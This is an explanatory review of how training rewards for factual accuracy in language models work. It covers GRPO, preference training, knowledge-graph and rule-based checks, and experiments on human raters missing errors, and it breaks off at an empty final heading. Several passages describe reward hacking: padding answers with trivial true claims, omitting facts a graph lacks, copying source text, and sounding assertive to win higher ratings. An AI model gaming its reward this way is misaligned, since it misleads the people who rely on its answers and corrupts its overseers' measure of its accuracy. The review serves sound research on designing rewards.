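# Knowledge graphs, rules and human feedback as training rewards for factual accuracy in language models

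## How a training reward for factual accuracy works

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this during pretraining, by fitting its predictions to a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, in stages known together as post-training, to make it answer questions usefully. In some of these stages, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the developers adjust the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer.

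A reward for factual accuracy depends at least partly on whether an answer is true. In the main designs, that judgment comes from people's opinions of whole answers, a check of each claim, a database of facts, or a set of logical rules.

### Hallucination and factual consistency

A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

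Part of their explanation is statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The rest of their explanation is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A training reward that scores answers this way teaches the model to guess.

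Factual consistency means agreement between what a model states and a specified source of truth, such as a document, a database or the world. The same answer can be consistent with one source and inconsistent with another. Suppose a user supplies a text that gives Google's founding year as 2001, and the model answers 1998. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) points out that this answer is correct about the world but unfaithful to the text. A developer would want to penalise it in a summarising tool but not in a general question-answering system.

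Researchers disagree about what counts as a "hallucination". Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, limit the term to conflicts with the user's input or the training data, and treat truth about the world separately, as factuality. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, they call the answer outdated but not hallucinated, while a broader usage counts any false statement as a hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to settle such disputes by requiring everyone to state which reference determines what is true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim in an answer is then labeled true, false or unknown. The "unknown" label is important for rewards because every practical reference is incomplete.

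### From example answers to rewards

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) illustrates the effect with the question "What is the capital of France?" A model fresh from pretraining may continue with more questions of the same kind, while a fine-tuned one answers that it is Paris. SFT uses the same next-word objective as pretraining, but on much smaller and more carefully chosen data. It shows the model good answers but gives no feedback on the model's own bad ones. Bang and colleagues also cite a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning on new facts can encourage a model to hallucinate.

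Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that verdict. After SFT, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and outputs a single score. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

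If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A's score is higher by 2, it gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the choices people made. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 3 does not mean "true", or even "good". In the last stage, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Training usually also penalizes the policy for drifting too far from the starting model.

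Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure, but another language model makes the choices. Its obvious attraction is price. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more and one AI preference costs under a cent. He describes human data as noisy but not very biased, and AI data as consistent but systematically affected by the judging model's errors. This tradeoff is awkward for factual accuracy because when the judging model treats a false claim as true, training rewards that claim.

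Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It measures how much more probable each answer is under the policy than under a frozen copy of the starting model. Training widens the gap in this measure between the better answer and the worse one. Basic DPO uses a fixed collection of pairs, so the policy never gets a score on an answer it has just written. Lambert notes that the probability of both answers can fall during training, as long as that of the worse one falls further.

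PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the older of two algorithms that learn from fresh answers. It estimates how much better or worse an answer is than expected from the policy, a quantity called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO trains an extra network, typically a copy of the language model, to estimate how good an answer to expect. PPO also limits the size of each change. With a typical limit of 20%, a word that had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it gets no further upward push from that batch of answers once its probability passes 0.12.

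### GRPO on four sampled answers

Most of the recent work on factual rewards uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It keeps PPO's limit on the size of changes but needs no extra network. The policy answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

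Suppose the policy is asked in which year Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the correct answer is 1903. It produces four answers, which the table scores under two schemes. Both schemes give 1 for a correct answer. The first gives 0 for anything else, while the second gives 0 for declining to answer and −1 for an error.

| Sampled answer | Reward, right or not | Advantage | Reward, errors cost −1 | Advantage |
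|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| 1911 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| 1905 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

Under right-or-not scoring, the mean is 0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.1875, and its square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for the others. (Some software divides the sum of the squared distances by three instead of four, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.) This scoring discourages "I don't know" as strongly as it discourages a false date. If errors lose a point, "I don't know" scores above the group average and becomes more likely.

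If all four answers earn the same reward, their distances from the mean and the standard deviation are all zero, and the formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator or setting the advantage to zero. Either way, the policy learns nothing from the question. A policy that gets a date wrong in every sample therefore never learns the correct date from a reward that only marks answers right or wrong.

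*DeepSeekMath* describes training a model with GRPO, using 64 sampled answers to each question. On two mathematics tests, this raised the accuracy of the majority answer among many samples, but not the chance that at least one sample was correct. The training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable at giving answers it could already produce. Mathematics is not recall, but the mechanism should, if anything, apply more strongly to facts, because a model cannot work out an arbitrary date by reasoning.

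Dividing by the standard deviation also gives questions more influence on the policy update when nearly all their answers are right or nearly all are wrong. For example, a single correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 in a group of four, but 7.94 in a group of 64. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. It gives less weight to hard questions that only one sample answered correctly, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

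### Facts as a graph

A right-or-not reward needs an answer key, and one way to get a large one is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. Each fact is a triple of the form (head entity, relation, tail entity). Here is a small graph:

- (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw)
- (Marie Curie, birth year, 1867)
- (Marie Curie, death year, 1934)
- (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics)
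- (Marie Curie, physics prize year, 1903)
- (Marie Curie, chemistry prize year, 1911)
- (Marie Curie, married, Pierre Curie)
- (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris)
- (Paris, located in, France)

A path is a chain of triples in which each triple starts where the previous one ended, and each triple is one hop. "Whom did Marie Curie marry?" takes one hop. "In which country was Marie Curie's husband born?" takes three, from Marie to Pierre, from Pierre to Paris and from Paris to France. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) uses such paths in a medical graph, where a path might lead from a symptom to a disease to a drug. Software can trace paths through the graph and turn each one into a question. The path contains both the correct answer and the facts that lead to it, so no person has to write either.

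### One wrong date, scored four ways

A language model might write, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, taught at a teacher-training college in Sèvres, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 and died in 1934." The only error is 1911, which is the year of her chemistry prize.

To give an **overall human preference**, a rater sees this sentence beside another answer and picks one. If the other answer is clumsier, the sentence with the wrong date may win, and the reward model then learns to give it the higher score. Suppose instead that the other answer is identical except that it has the correct date, 1903. Raters who look up the date will choose the correct version, while those who don't will split about evenly. If no rater looks it up, the score difference is therefore about zero, and the reward doesn't favour the right date. Even a careful rater's choice applies to the whole answer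 and doesn't identify the date as the reason. An overall preference does cover relevance, tone and clarity, which the narrower checks leave out. The experiments on human feedback provide evidence on how much raters neglect facts.

**A claim-by-claim check** splits the answer into atomic claims, the smallest pieces that a verifier can judge true or false by themselves. The sentence contains six: born in Warsaw, born in 1867, taught in Sèvres, shared the physics prize, did so in 1911, died in 1934. Five are true, so a reward equal to the share of true claims is 0.83. The check also identifies which claim is wrong. But the score depends on how the answer is split, since a program that treats the prize and its year as one claim gets four out of five, or 0.80. It also depends on the verifier having good evidence. And adding four true but trivial claims would raise the score to 0.90 with the date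 still wrong. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The problem grows with the length of the answer, so designers of rewards for long answers have to address it.

In a graph lookup, software tries to match each claim to a triple in the small graph. Four claims agree with the graph. The prize year conflicts with it, because the graph has 1903. The job in Sèvres is missing from the graph, even though Curie did teach there, so the designer has to decide how the reward should score claims that the graph doesn't cover.

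If the true statement missing from the graph counts as an error, the score is four out of six, or 0.67. The policy can then raise its reward to 0.80 by deleting that statement, and over many answers it learns to state only what the graph contains. If missing facts do not count, the score is four out of five from the start, but the policy can invent claims about subjects the graph does not cover without lowering its reward. A separate "unknown" label exposes the problem but does not solve it. For example, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts claims into supported, refuted and lacking enough information, and trains its model of truthfulness only on the first two groups.

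Matching a claim to the graph can also fail. A loose lookup that checks only whether "Marie Curie", "Nobel Prize" and "1911" occur together would accept the false claim that she won the physics prize in 1911, because she won the chemistry prize that year.

A **logical rule** might require that any prize fall between a person's birth and death. The year 1911 lies between 1867 and 1934, so the sentence gets full marks. If the model had written 1861, the rule would have caught the error from the sentence alone, without a database. Rules detect only contradictions, so they miss a false statement that is consistent with everything around it. They can catch more errors when they have more premises. If the answer also mentioned that Curie shared the prize with her husband and that he died in 1906, a rule that prizewinners must be alive would flag a conflict, though it could not identify which date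 was wrong. A rule also can't check the job in Sèvres unless some other fact bears on it.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so a reward can score the final answer (an outcome reward) or the reasoning steps (a process reward).

A model asked for the country where Marie Curie's husband was born might reason that she married Pierre Curie, that Pierre was born in Lyon, that Lyon is in France, and that the answer is therefore France. The answer is right, but the birthplace is made up. An outcome reward gives full marks, so training makes the whole chain more likely, including the false step. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one way reinforcement learning strengthens made-up reasoning. A process reward that checks the three factual steps gives two out of three and can identify the second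 as wrong. In *DeepSeekMath*'s process version of GRPO, each word receives the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps from that point on, so training can make some parts of an answer more likely and others less likely.

Judging each step for a process reward takes more work than judging only the final answer, and the judgements contain mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels in one carefully annotated set of mathematical steps are wrong. If every true step earns credit, a model can also raise its reward by padding its reasoning with true but useless facts. For these reasons, designers often combine a process reward with an outcome reward.

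### Counting errors and refusals

Each question in a test of short factual answers ends in one of three ways, so the correct rate, the incorrect rate and the refusal rate add up to 100%. All three are shares of all the questions asked. Precision on answered questions leaves the refusals out:

precision on answered questions = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Researchers often add an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of this precision and the correct rate, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low.

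The incorrect rate looks most like a measure of how much the model hallucinates, but it is easy to misread. To illustrate, we can compare a hypothetical model's results on 100 questions before training with three possible outcomes of training.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Refused | Precision on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 60 | 10 | 33% |
| Declines 20 questions it used to get wrong | 30 | 40 | 30 | 43% |
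| Declines 30 more questions at random | 20 | 40 | 40 | 33% |
| Answers 20 more questions correctly | 50 | 40 | 10 | 56% |

In every case the incorrect rate falls from 60% to 40%, which cuts errors by a third, but only the model in the last row gives more correct answers. The model that declines 20 questions it used to get wrong has learned no new facts, but it has become better at separating what it can answer from what it cannot. That improvement is useful, particularly where a wrong answer does harm. Random declining shows no such improvement, because it removes ten correct answers along with twenty wrong ones and leaves precision unchanged. Bang and colleagues point out that refusing when uncertain prevents hallucinated content but does not improve a model's factual knowledge.

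Precision can also mislead, because a model that answers one easy question out of 100 correctly and declines the rest has a precision of 100%. A reader therefore needs both the correct rate and the refusal rate to judge a claim about fewer errors. If a paper reports only two of the correct, refusal and error rates, the third is 100% minus their sum.

The meaning of a higher correct rate depends on where the test questions came from. Kansal and Jha derive their training questions, rewards and main test from the same medical graph, though they keep the test's paths and entities separate from those used in training. A gain on such a test shows that the model has become better at answering the kind of question generated from the graph. Testing whether it also states fewer falsehoods about matters outside the graph requires questions from another source.

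## Human feedback: overall preferences and marked errors

People can supply a training reward by scoring or comparing whole answers, as RLHF normally does, or by marking the words that are wrong. In the example of Marie Curie's prize, whole-answer comparisons favoured the correct date only if some raters looked it up. Several experiments measure how often raters catch such errors and what happens to a model trained on overall scores.

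### What an overall score leaves out

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked two separate groups of crowdworkers to judge the same 900 texts. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by four language models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The other group answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error, such as whether a text stated something false, misrepresented the material in the request, repeated itself or refused a reasonable request.

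The researchers then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a text's overall score from its errors. Each weight estimates how many points a text loses for one kind of error when the others stay the same. Refusals had the largest weight, while false statements and misrepresentations had much smaller ones. This ranking is partly reasonable, because a refusal is useless, while a summary with one wrong figure may still be useful. As a training reward, though, it encourages a model to guess rather than refuse, as tests do when they grade answers only as right or not.

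The low weight could mean that raters forgave false statements or that they overlooked them. Other results from the same experiment suggest that overlooking explains at least part of it. Annotators agreed less about false statements than about any other error, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals. They also let their general impression of a text affect the label. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different request from the one shown. Annotators marked these irrelevant texts as false more often, although they were no more likely to be false.

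A second experiment tested whether tone hides errors. The researchers told five models to answer in particular styles, such as cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers who had not seen these instructions marked errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers more carefully themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

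| Instruction on tone | Crowdworkers' estimate | Researchers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Without an instruction on tone, the crowdworkers' rate was about a fifth of the researchers' rate, and for assertive answers it was less than a tenth. The researchers' estimates are based on about 60 answers per style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three answers and could easily be chance. The gap between the two groups is too large to be chance. Some of it may come from how Hosking and colleagues combined the labels. Several people judged each answer and the most common label was used, so an annotator who looked up a claim and found it false would be outvoted if the others missed the error.

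Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two ratings. A policy could therefore earn more reward by sounding more assertive without becoming more accurate. Preliminary evidence suggests that this happens. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B in answers of equal rated quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether RLHF is the cause.

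### How ordinary alignment can add false statements

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured how ordinary alignment training changes the number of false statements a model makes. The researchers asked the pretrained version of Llama 2 70B for biographies of 183 people, and a program split each biography into atomic claims and checked them against Wikipedia. With five example biographies to imitate, the pretrained model wrote about 15 correct claims and 14 false ones per person. The researchers then aligned it using SFT on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, followed by DPO on pairs chosen for how well they followed instructions. The aligned model wrote about 25 correct claims and 35 false ones per person.

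One cause is supervised fine-tuning. A human-written answer may contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining, and imitating it teaches the model to state things it doesn't know. Lin and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B. In the biographies the model wrote on its own, 39.1% of claims were correct, compared with 55.4% when it could consult retrieved documents. Fine-tuning on the more accurate biographies written with retrieval produced a model with 35.7% correct claims, while fine-tuning on the biographies it wrote on its own gave 37.9%.

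The difference was much larger with DPO. Using the document-based biographies as the better answers and the model's own as the worse ones cut the share of correct claims to 23.5%. Training pushed the model towards the kind of detail that the documents had supplied, which it made up when it didn't have them. When the model wrote both answers in each pair and the better one was chosen using the claim check, the share rose to 41.6%. Models seem to become more accurate by learning which of their own answers are accurate, and less accurate by imitating answers that rest on knowledge they lack.

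The other cause is the reward used in the reinforcement learning stage, which Lin and colleagues carried out with DPO. Standard rewards favour long, detailed answers, which leave more room for error. In the 70B experiment, DPO made biographies about 22% longer and raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. The fine-tuned model scored its own answers to create the preference pairs, so the experiment shows the effect of a general-purpose quality score and doesn't directly measure that of human raters. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 70B, which was trained on human preferences, made 43.6 false claims per biography, though its training differed in other ways too.

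The remedy changes both SFT and DPO, but only for instructions that call for facts. SFT keeps the human-written answer for "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon", but uses answers written by the pretrained model for "Please give me a brief history of coffee". DPO then gets additional pairs for the factual instructions. The fine-tuned model writes four answers, a claim checker with access to retrieved documents computes the share of correct claims in each, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares form a pair. The researchers discard the pair if the two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

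The table compares this method with ordinary alignment on the biographies. The last column shows the share of 805 general instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answer to that of the ordinarily aligned model.

| Llama 2 70B after | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct | Preferred on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, with five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% | not tested |
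| Ordinary SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary SFT, DPO on factual pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Compared with ordinary alignment, FLAME removed 6.5 false claims per biography and added 1.3 correct ones, so the improvement did not come simply from making fewer claims. DPO on factual pairs alone removed more false claims, but it also removed almost five correct ones and made the model less helpful. FLAME does sometimes produce shorter answers, such as one about an obscure actress that also contained fewer mistakes.

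Even with this gain, FLAME's share of correct claims stayed below the pretrained model's. The reward also resembles the biography test, since both check claims against retrieved text. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the ordinary and FLAME models both scored 30.5% on the main measure. FLAME seems to have changed which claims the model includes in long answers more than it changed the model's knowledge.

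### Marking the errors

Marking the false sentences in an answer gives the training process information that an overall score loses. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, built a reward from such marks. Their model, a version of Google's T5-large, was given a question and Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer of a few sentences. They first fine-tuned it on 1,000 human-written answers. Annotators then marked errors in its answers to about 2,850 other training questions.

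Annotators recorded three categories of error. They marked any text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. In the remaining text, they marked facts that contradicted the passages or did not appear in them. They also listed information in the passages that the answer should have included but didn't. "False" in this experiment therefore means unsupported by the passages, so annotators didn't have to search the web or rely on memory.

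Wu and colleagues had two annotators mark each of 300 answers to measure how often they agreed. The pairs rarely marked exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore scored each category over a unit of text large enough for annotators to agree on.

| Error category | Unit of text | Agreement | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
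| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence | 83% | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 0.5 |
| Incomplete | Whole answer | 85% | 0.3 |

Each category has its own reward model. The models for relevance and factuality give +1 to a unit with no error and −1 to a unit with one. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score, which it learns from pairs of more and less complete answers. Each score counts at the last word of its unit, so the reward for a word is

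reward = sum of (weight × score) over the units that end at that word − drift penalty

The drift penalty grows as the policy makes the word more probable than the starting model did.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the rewards with a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer begins by claiming that it takes longer. This sentence is relevant but false, so it receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The next sentence correctly states that water boils at a lower temperature there, and receives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The completeness model adds 0.3 at the end. An ordinary preference model would give the whole answer one number at its last word, −0.35 in their illustration. With separate rewards, PPO can treat the false sentence and the true one differently.

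For comparison, the same annotators ranked pairs of answers by overall quality, and the researchers trained another copy of the model with ordinary RLHF. The reward model trained on these rankings picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly.

Human evaluators checked answers to 200 test questions and found the fewest factual errors in the model that had learned from marked errors. The factuality reward model rated 74.9% of sentences as error-free after SFT, 78.1% after preference RLHF and 81.6% after training on marked errors. Training optimized for this same reward model's scores, so the human check is better evidence. When people compared the overall quality of the two RLHF models, they preferred the one trained on marked errors in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on preferences in 24.5%,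 and saw no difference in the rest.

Preference RLHF also reduced factual errors considerably, which seems to conflict with the findings of Hosking and colleagues. The likely reason is that Wu's annotators had the relevant passages and were told to compare answers by the errors they found. Overall preferences can evidently reflect factual accuracy if raters are able to check the facts and are told to do so.

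The three rewards also conflict with each other. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened the average answer from 75 to 110 words and raised the share of sentences without a factual error from 76% to 86%. Much of the additional text came from the passages. With no relevance reward at all, answers averaged 179 words and were largely copied. Copying is a safe way to satisfy a factuality reward that checks against a supplied text, particularly as the reward model made many of its mistakes on paraphrased sentences. The experiment is therefore good evidence about faithfulness to a given document, but it provides little evidence about how accurately a model answers from memory.

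### Whether people still miss errors

The models in these experiments are weak by current standards. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a rare mistake in a fluent and mostly correct answer may be harder to find. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested this with 541 chatbot answers to medical questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Twenty people, including medical experts, medical students and AI researchers, checked each section of an answer for errors, as did GPT-5. Cecil and Freedman then asked new medical experts and professional-style fact-checkers to decide on 834 sections. On nearly all of these, the original annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

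An individual annotator caught only 21% of the errors that the medical experts confirmed and 20% of those that the fact-checkers confirmed. When annotators did mark an error, the experts upheld it 87% of the time. Training data for a reward model built from such labels would contain few false alarms but many false statements labeled "correct".

The 21% figure probably overstates the failure somewhat. The annotators' instructions did not require them to verify citations, while the experts could count a non-existent publication as a minor error. The experts also saw comments from the annotators and GPT-5 before making their final decision, and a persuasive but wrong comment could have swayed them. Still, the experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgements, which they made before reading any comments.

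The AI researchers caught 37% of the errors that the experts confirmed, the students 22%, and the medical experts in the first round only 12%. These groups worked on different sections, so the ranking may be partly accidental. Students and AI researchers also had to find at least one source for each answer, while medical experts could rely on what they already knew. Cecil and Freedman suggest this as a possible reason for the experts' low score.

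GPT-5 found 71% of the errors that the medical experts confirmed, and 90% of the sections it flagged contained a confirmed error. The comparison favours GPT-5 because its own flags helped decide which sections the experts reviewed. New runs of GPT-5, whose flags had not influenced that selection, did worse but still found far more errors than an individual annotator. GPT-5 also missed some errors that people caught.

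High agreement between annotators can hide this problem. Pairs of first-round annotators agreed on 85% of the sections, but mostly because neither had marked anything. Both marked an error in only 2%. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Similar caution applies to the 92% agreement in Wu's experiment, although errors were much more common there, appearing in about a third of the sentences in the factuality model's training data.

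Overall ratings were no better at revealing errors. Cecil and Freedman also asked the annotators how accurate each answer was as a whole. Most answers with at least three sections and the highest possible rating had an error in at least one section. Reward models for RLHF learn from this kind of judgment of the whole answer.

People do much better when they have a verified answer to compare with. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked the responses of 17 models against verified answers and supporting evidence, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 to 0.98. Two people can agree and both be wrong, for instance if the verified answer contains a mistake, but the contrast with 0.15 suggests that much of the difficulty is in noticing a doubtful claim and finding evidence about it. Marking the exact words is also difficult. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 passages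 that crowdworkers had marked in several labelling tasks and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, even though the workers had passed a qualification test.

### Evidence helps more than a verdict

If finding evidence is the difficult part, software could do that and leave the decision to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models. Human raters, who could search the web, judged whether each sentence was accurate. Individual raters matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote matched them 80.6% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine matched them 87.7% of the time.

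The majority vote helps here because every rater must judge the same sentence. When raters search a long answer for errors, most of them may miss a given error, and a majority vote then discards the mark of the person who noticed it.

The AI rater judged each sentence many times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using human verdicts for these sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

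Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of raters different parts of the AI rater's work on the difficult sentences. Seeing search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. These raters did better than unaided raters when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. Groups that also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with a majority vote of people who saw only the evidence gave the best result, 91.3%.

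With practice, unaided individual raters reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set in a later round. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more signs that AI suggestions can weaken human checking. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, some factual and others about matters such as deception or bias. One form of help showed raters three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, with a short reason for each. On a set of factual questions called FACTS, the majority vote was 26.3 percentage points less accurate with this help than without it. Across all the tasks, when Sonnet's own answer was wrong, unaided majorities were right 36.7% of the time and assisted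 majorities 20.6%. The researchers did not design the comparison to prove cause and effect, and the assistant had no search engine, but the pattern matches the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues observed.

Such over-reliance harms a training reward more than ordinary noise does, because it adds an AI judge's systematic errors to the human labels.

### What the labels cost

Marking errors does not always cost more than comparing answers. Wu and colleagues paid about $1.65 per question for either kind of label, and each took about six minutes. But the comparison task involved ranking six pairs of answers, so a single comparison would have cost less. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for overall scores on a pair of texts and £0.60 for marking the errors in them. Writing a good answer from scratch takes longer than either kind of feedback, about 15 minutes for the kind of question Wu and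 colleagues used.

Expert labour is much more expensive. Cecil and Freedman paid their fact-checkers about $30 an hour and the medical experts who made the final decisions $130. At the experts' rate, six minutes of work costs $13, about eight times what Wu's annotators received. Two medical experts who reviewed the same section still agreed on whether it contained an error only 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers 67% of the time. The sections were chosen because earlier judgements conflicted, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

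### What only people can judge

These findings are a strong argument against using an overall human score as the only check on facts, but they do not show that human feedback is unnecessary, because a good answer has to do more than avoid false statements. When Lin and colleagues used only factual pairs for DPO in their FLAME experiments, the model made fewer errors but lost to the ordinarily aligned model on general instructions. Wu's model filled its answers with copied text when it had no reward for relevance.

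An answer can also mislead even when a database supports each of its facts. Cecil and Freedman asked annotators to judge whether an answer conveyed the right degree of certainty, risk and urgency. In one of their examples, a chatbot lists Kawasaki disease among common causes of a rash with fever in children. A knowledge graph could correctly link the disease to both symptoms, but the disease is rare, and calling it common could frighten a parent needlessly. A graph could also store how common each disease is, but deciding how much alarm an answer should convey still takes judgement.

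Some questions have no agreed answer that a database could store. Cecil and Freedman's guidelines mention how long the flu virus survives on surfaces, for which reliable medical sources give 24 hours, 48 hours or other limits. A database with a single figure would mark every other figure as false. A person can recognise that the sources differ and reward an answer that acknowledges this, although the low agreement among annotators shows that people won't always do so.

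Jain and colleagues give further reasons to keep people involved. Human judgement is by definition the standard for what people want. People and AI raters also have different weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one may not fool the other. Results from Shi and colleagues offer some support for this difference. On 12.7% of all items, the unaided human majority was right and Sonnet was wrong. Human errors also overlapped less with either AI model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer, but on average even the best rules did slightly worse than simply using the more accurate of the two sources.

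These arguments support having people judge relevance, usefulness and disputed questions, and giving them evidence when they have to judge facts. Developers can also replace human labels with a knowledge graph where a suitable one exists, or add logical rules to a preference model. Even then, they often still rely on human judgement. For example, careful human raters produced the reference labels that Jain and colleagues used to evaluate their AI rater.

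## A medical knowledge graph in place of human judges

Checks against a knowledge graph give the same result every time and are never skipped, so they avoid the inattention that weakens human labels. *RLKGF* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from knowledge graph feedback, used a medical graph in place of RLHF's reward model to train small language models to diagnose patients. The model reads a patient's symptoms and a list of possible diseases, then names one disease or answers "UNKNOWN".

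### From symptoms to a reward

The graph contains only facts of the form (disease, causes, symptom). For each patient, software finds the reported symptoms in the graph, then every disease linked to at least one of them, and then all the other symptoms of those diseases. The diseases in this subgraph are the candidate diagnoses, and each gets two scores.

The first score comes from a random walk with restart. Imagine a walker who starts at one of the reported symptoms. At each step, the walker either follows a random link, with probability c, or jumps back to the starting symptom, with probability 1 − c. The share of time that the walker spends at a disease over a long walk is the disease's score. Software finds these shares by repeating one calculation until the numbers settle:

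new shares = c × (link matrix × current shares) + (1 − c) × start

The link matrix holds the probability of moving from each entity to each of its neighbours, and "start" is 1 for the starting symptom and 0 for everything else. Yan and colleagues set c to 0.7. In their formula, c is the probability of continuing the walk, although they call it the restart probability. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.7, and larger ones generally made the graph's own diagnoses more accurate, probably because the walk then covers more of the graph.

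The second score comes from a graph convolutional network, which represents each entity as a list of numbers. Each of its two layers mixes an entity's numbers with those of its neighbours and multiplies the result by a table of weights. After both layers, a disease's numbers reflect every entity within two links of it. The score is the cosine similarity between the disease's numbers and the symptom's, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional. Yan and colleagues say their method needs no reward-model training, but they don't explain how they set the network's weights.

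A softmax then turns each set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, and a low temperature widens the gaps between candidates. The reward for naming a disease is a weighted average:

reward = µ × similarity score + (1 − µ) × walk score

The weight µ can be learned, but a small fixed value worked better, so the reward depends mostly on the walk. PPO then trains the model on this reward.

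### Two diseases and three symptoms

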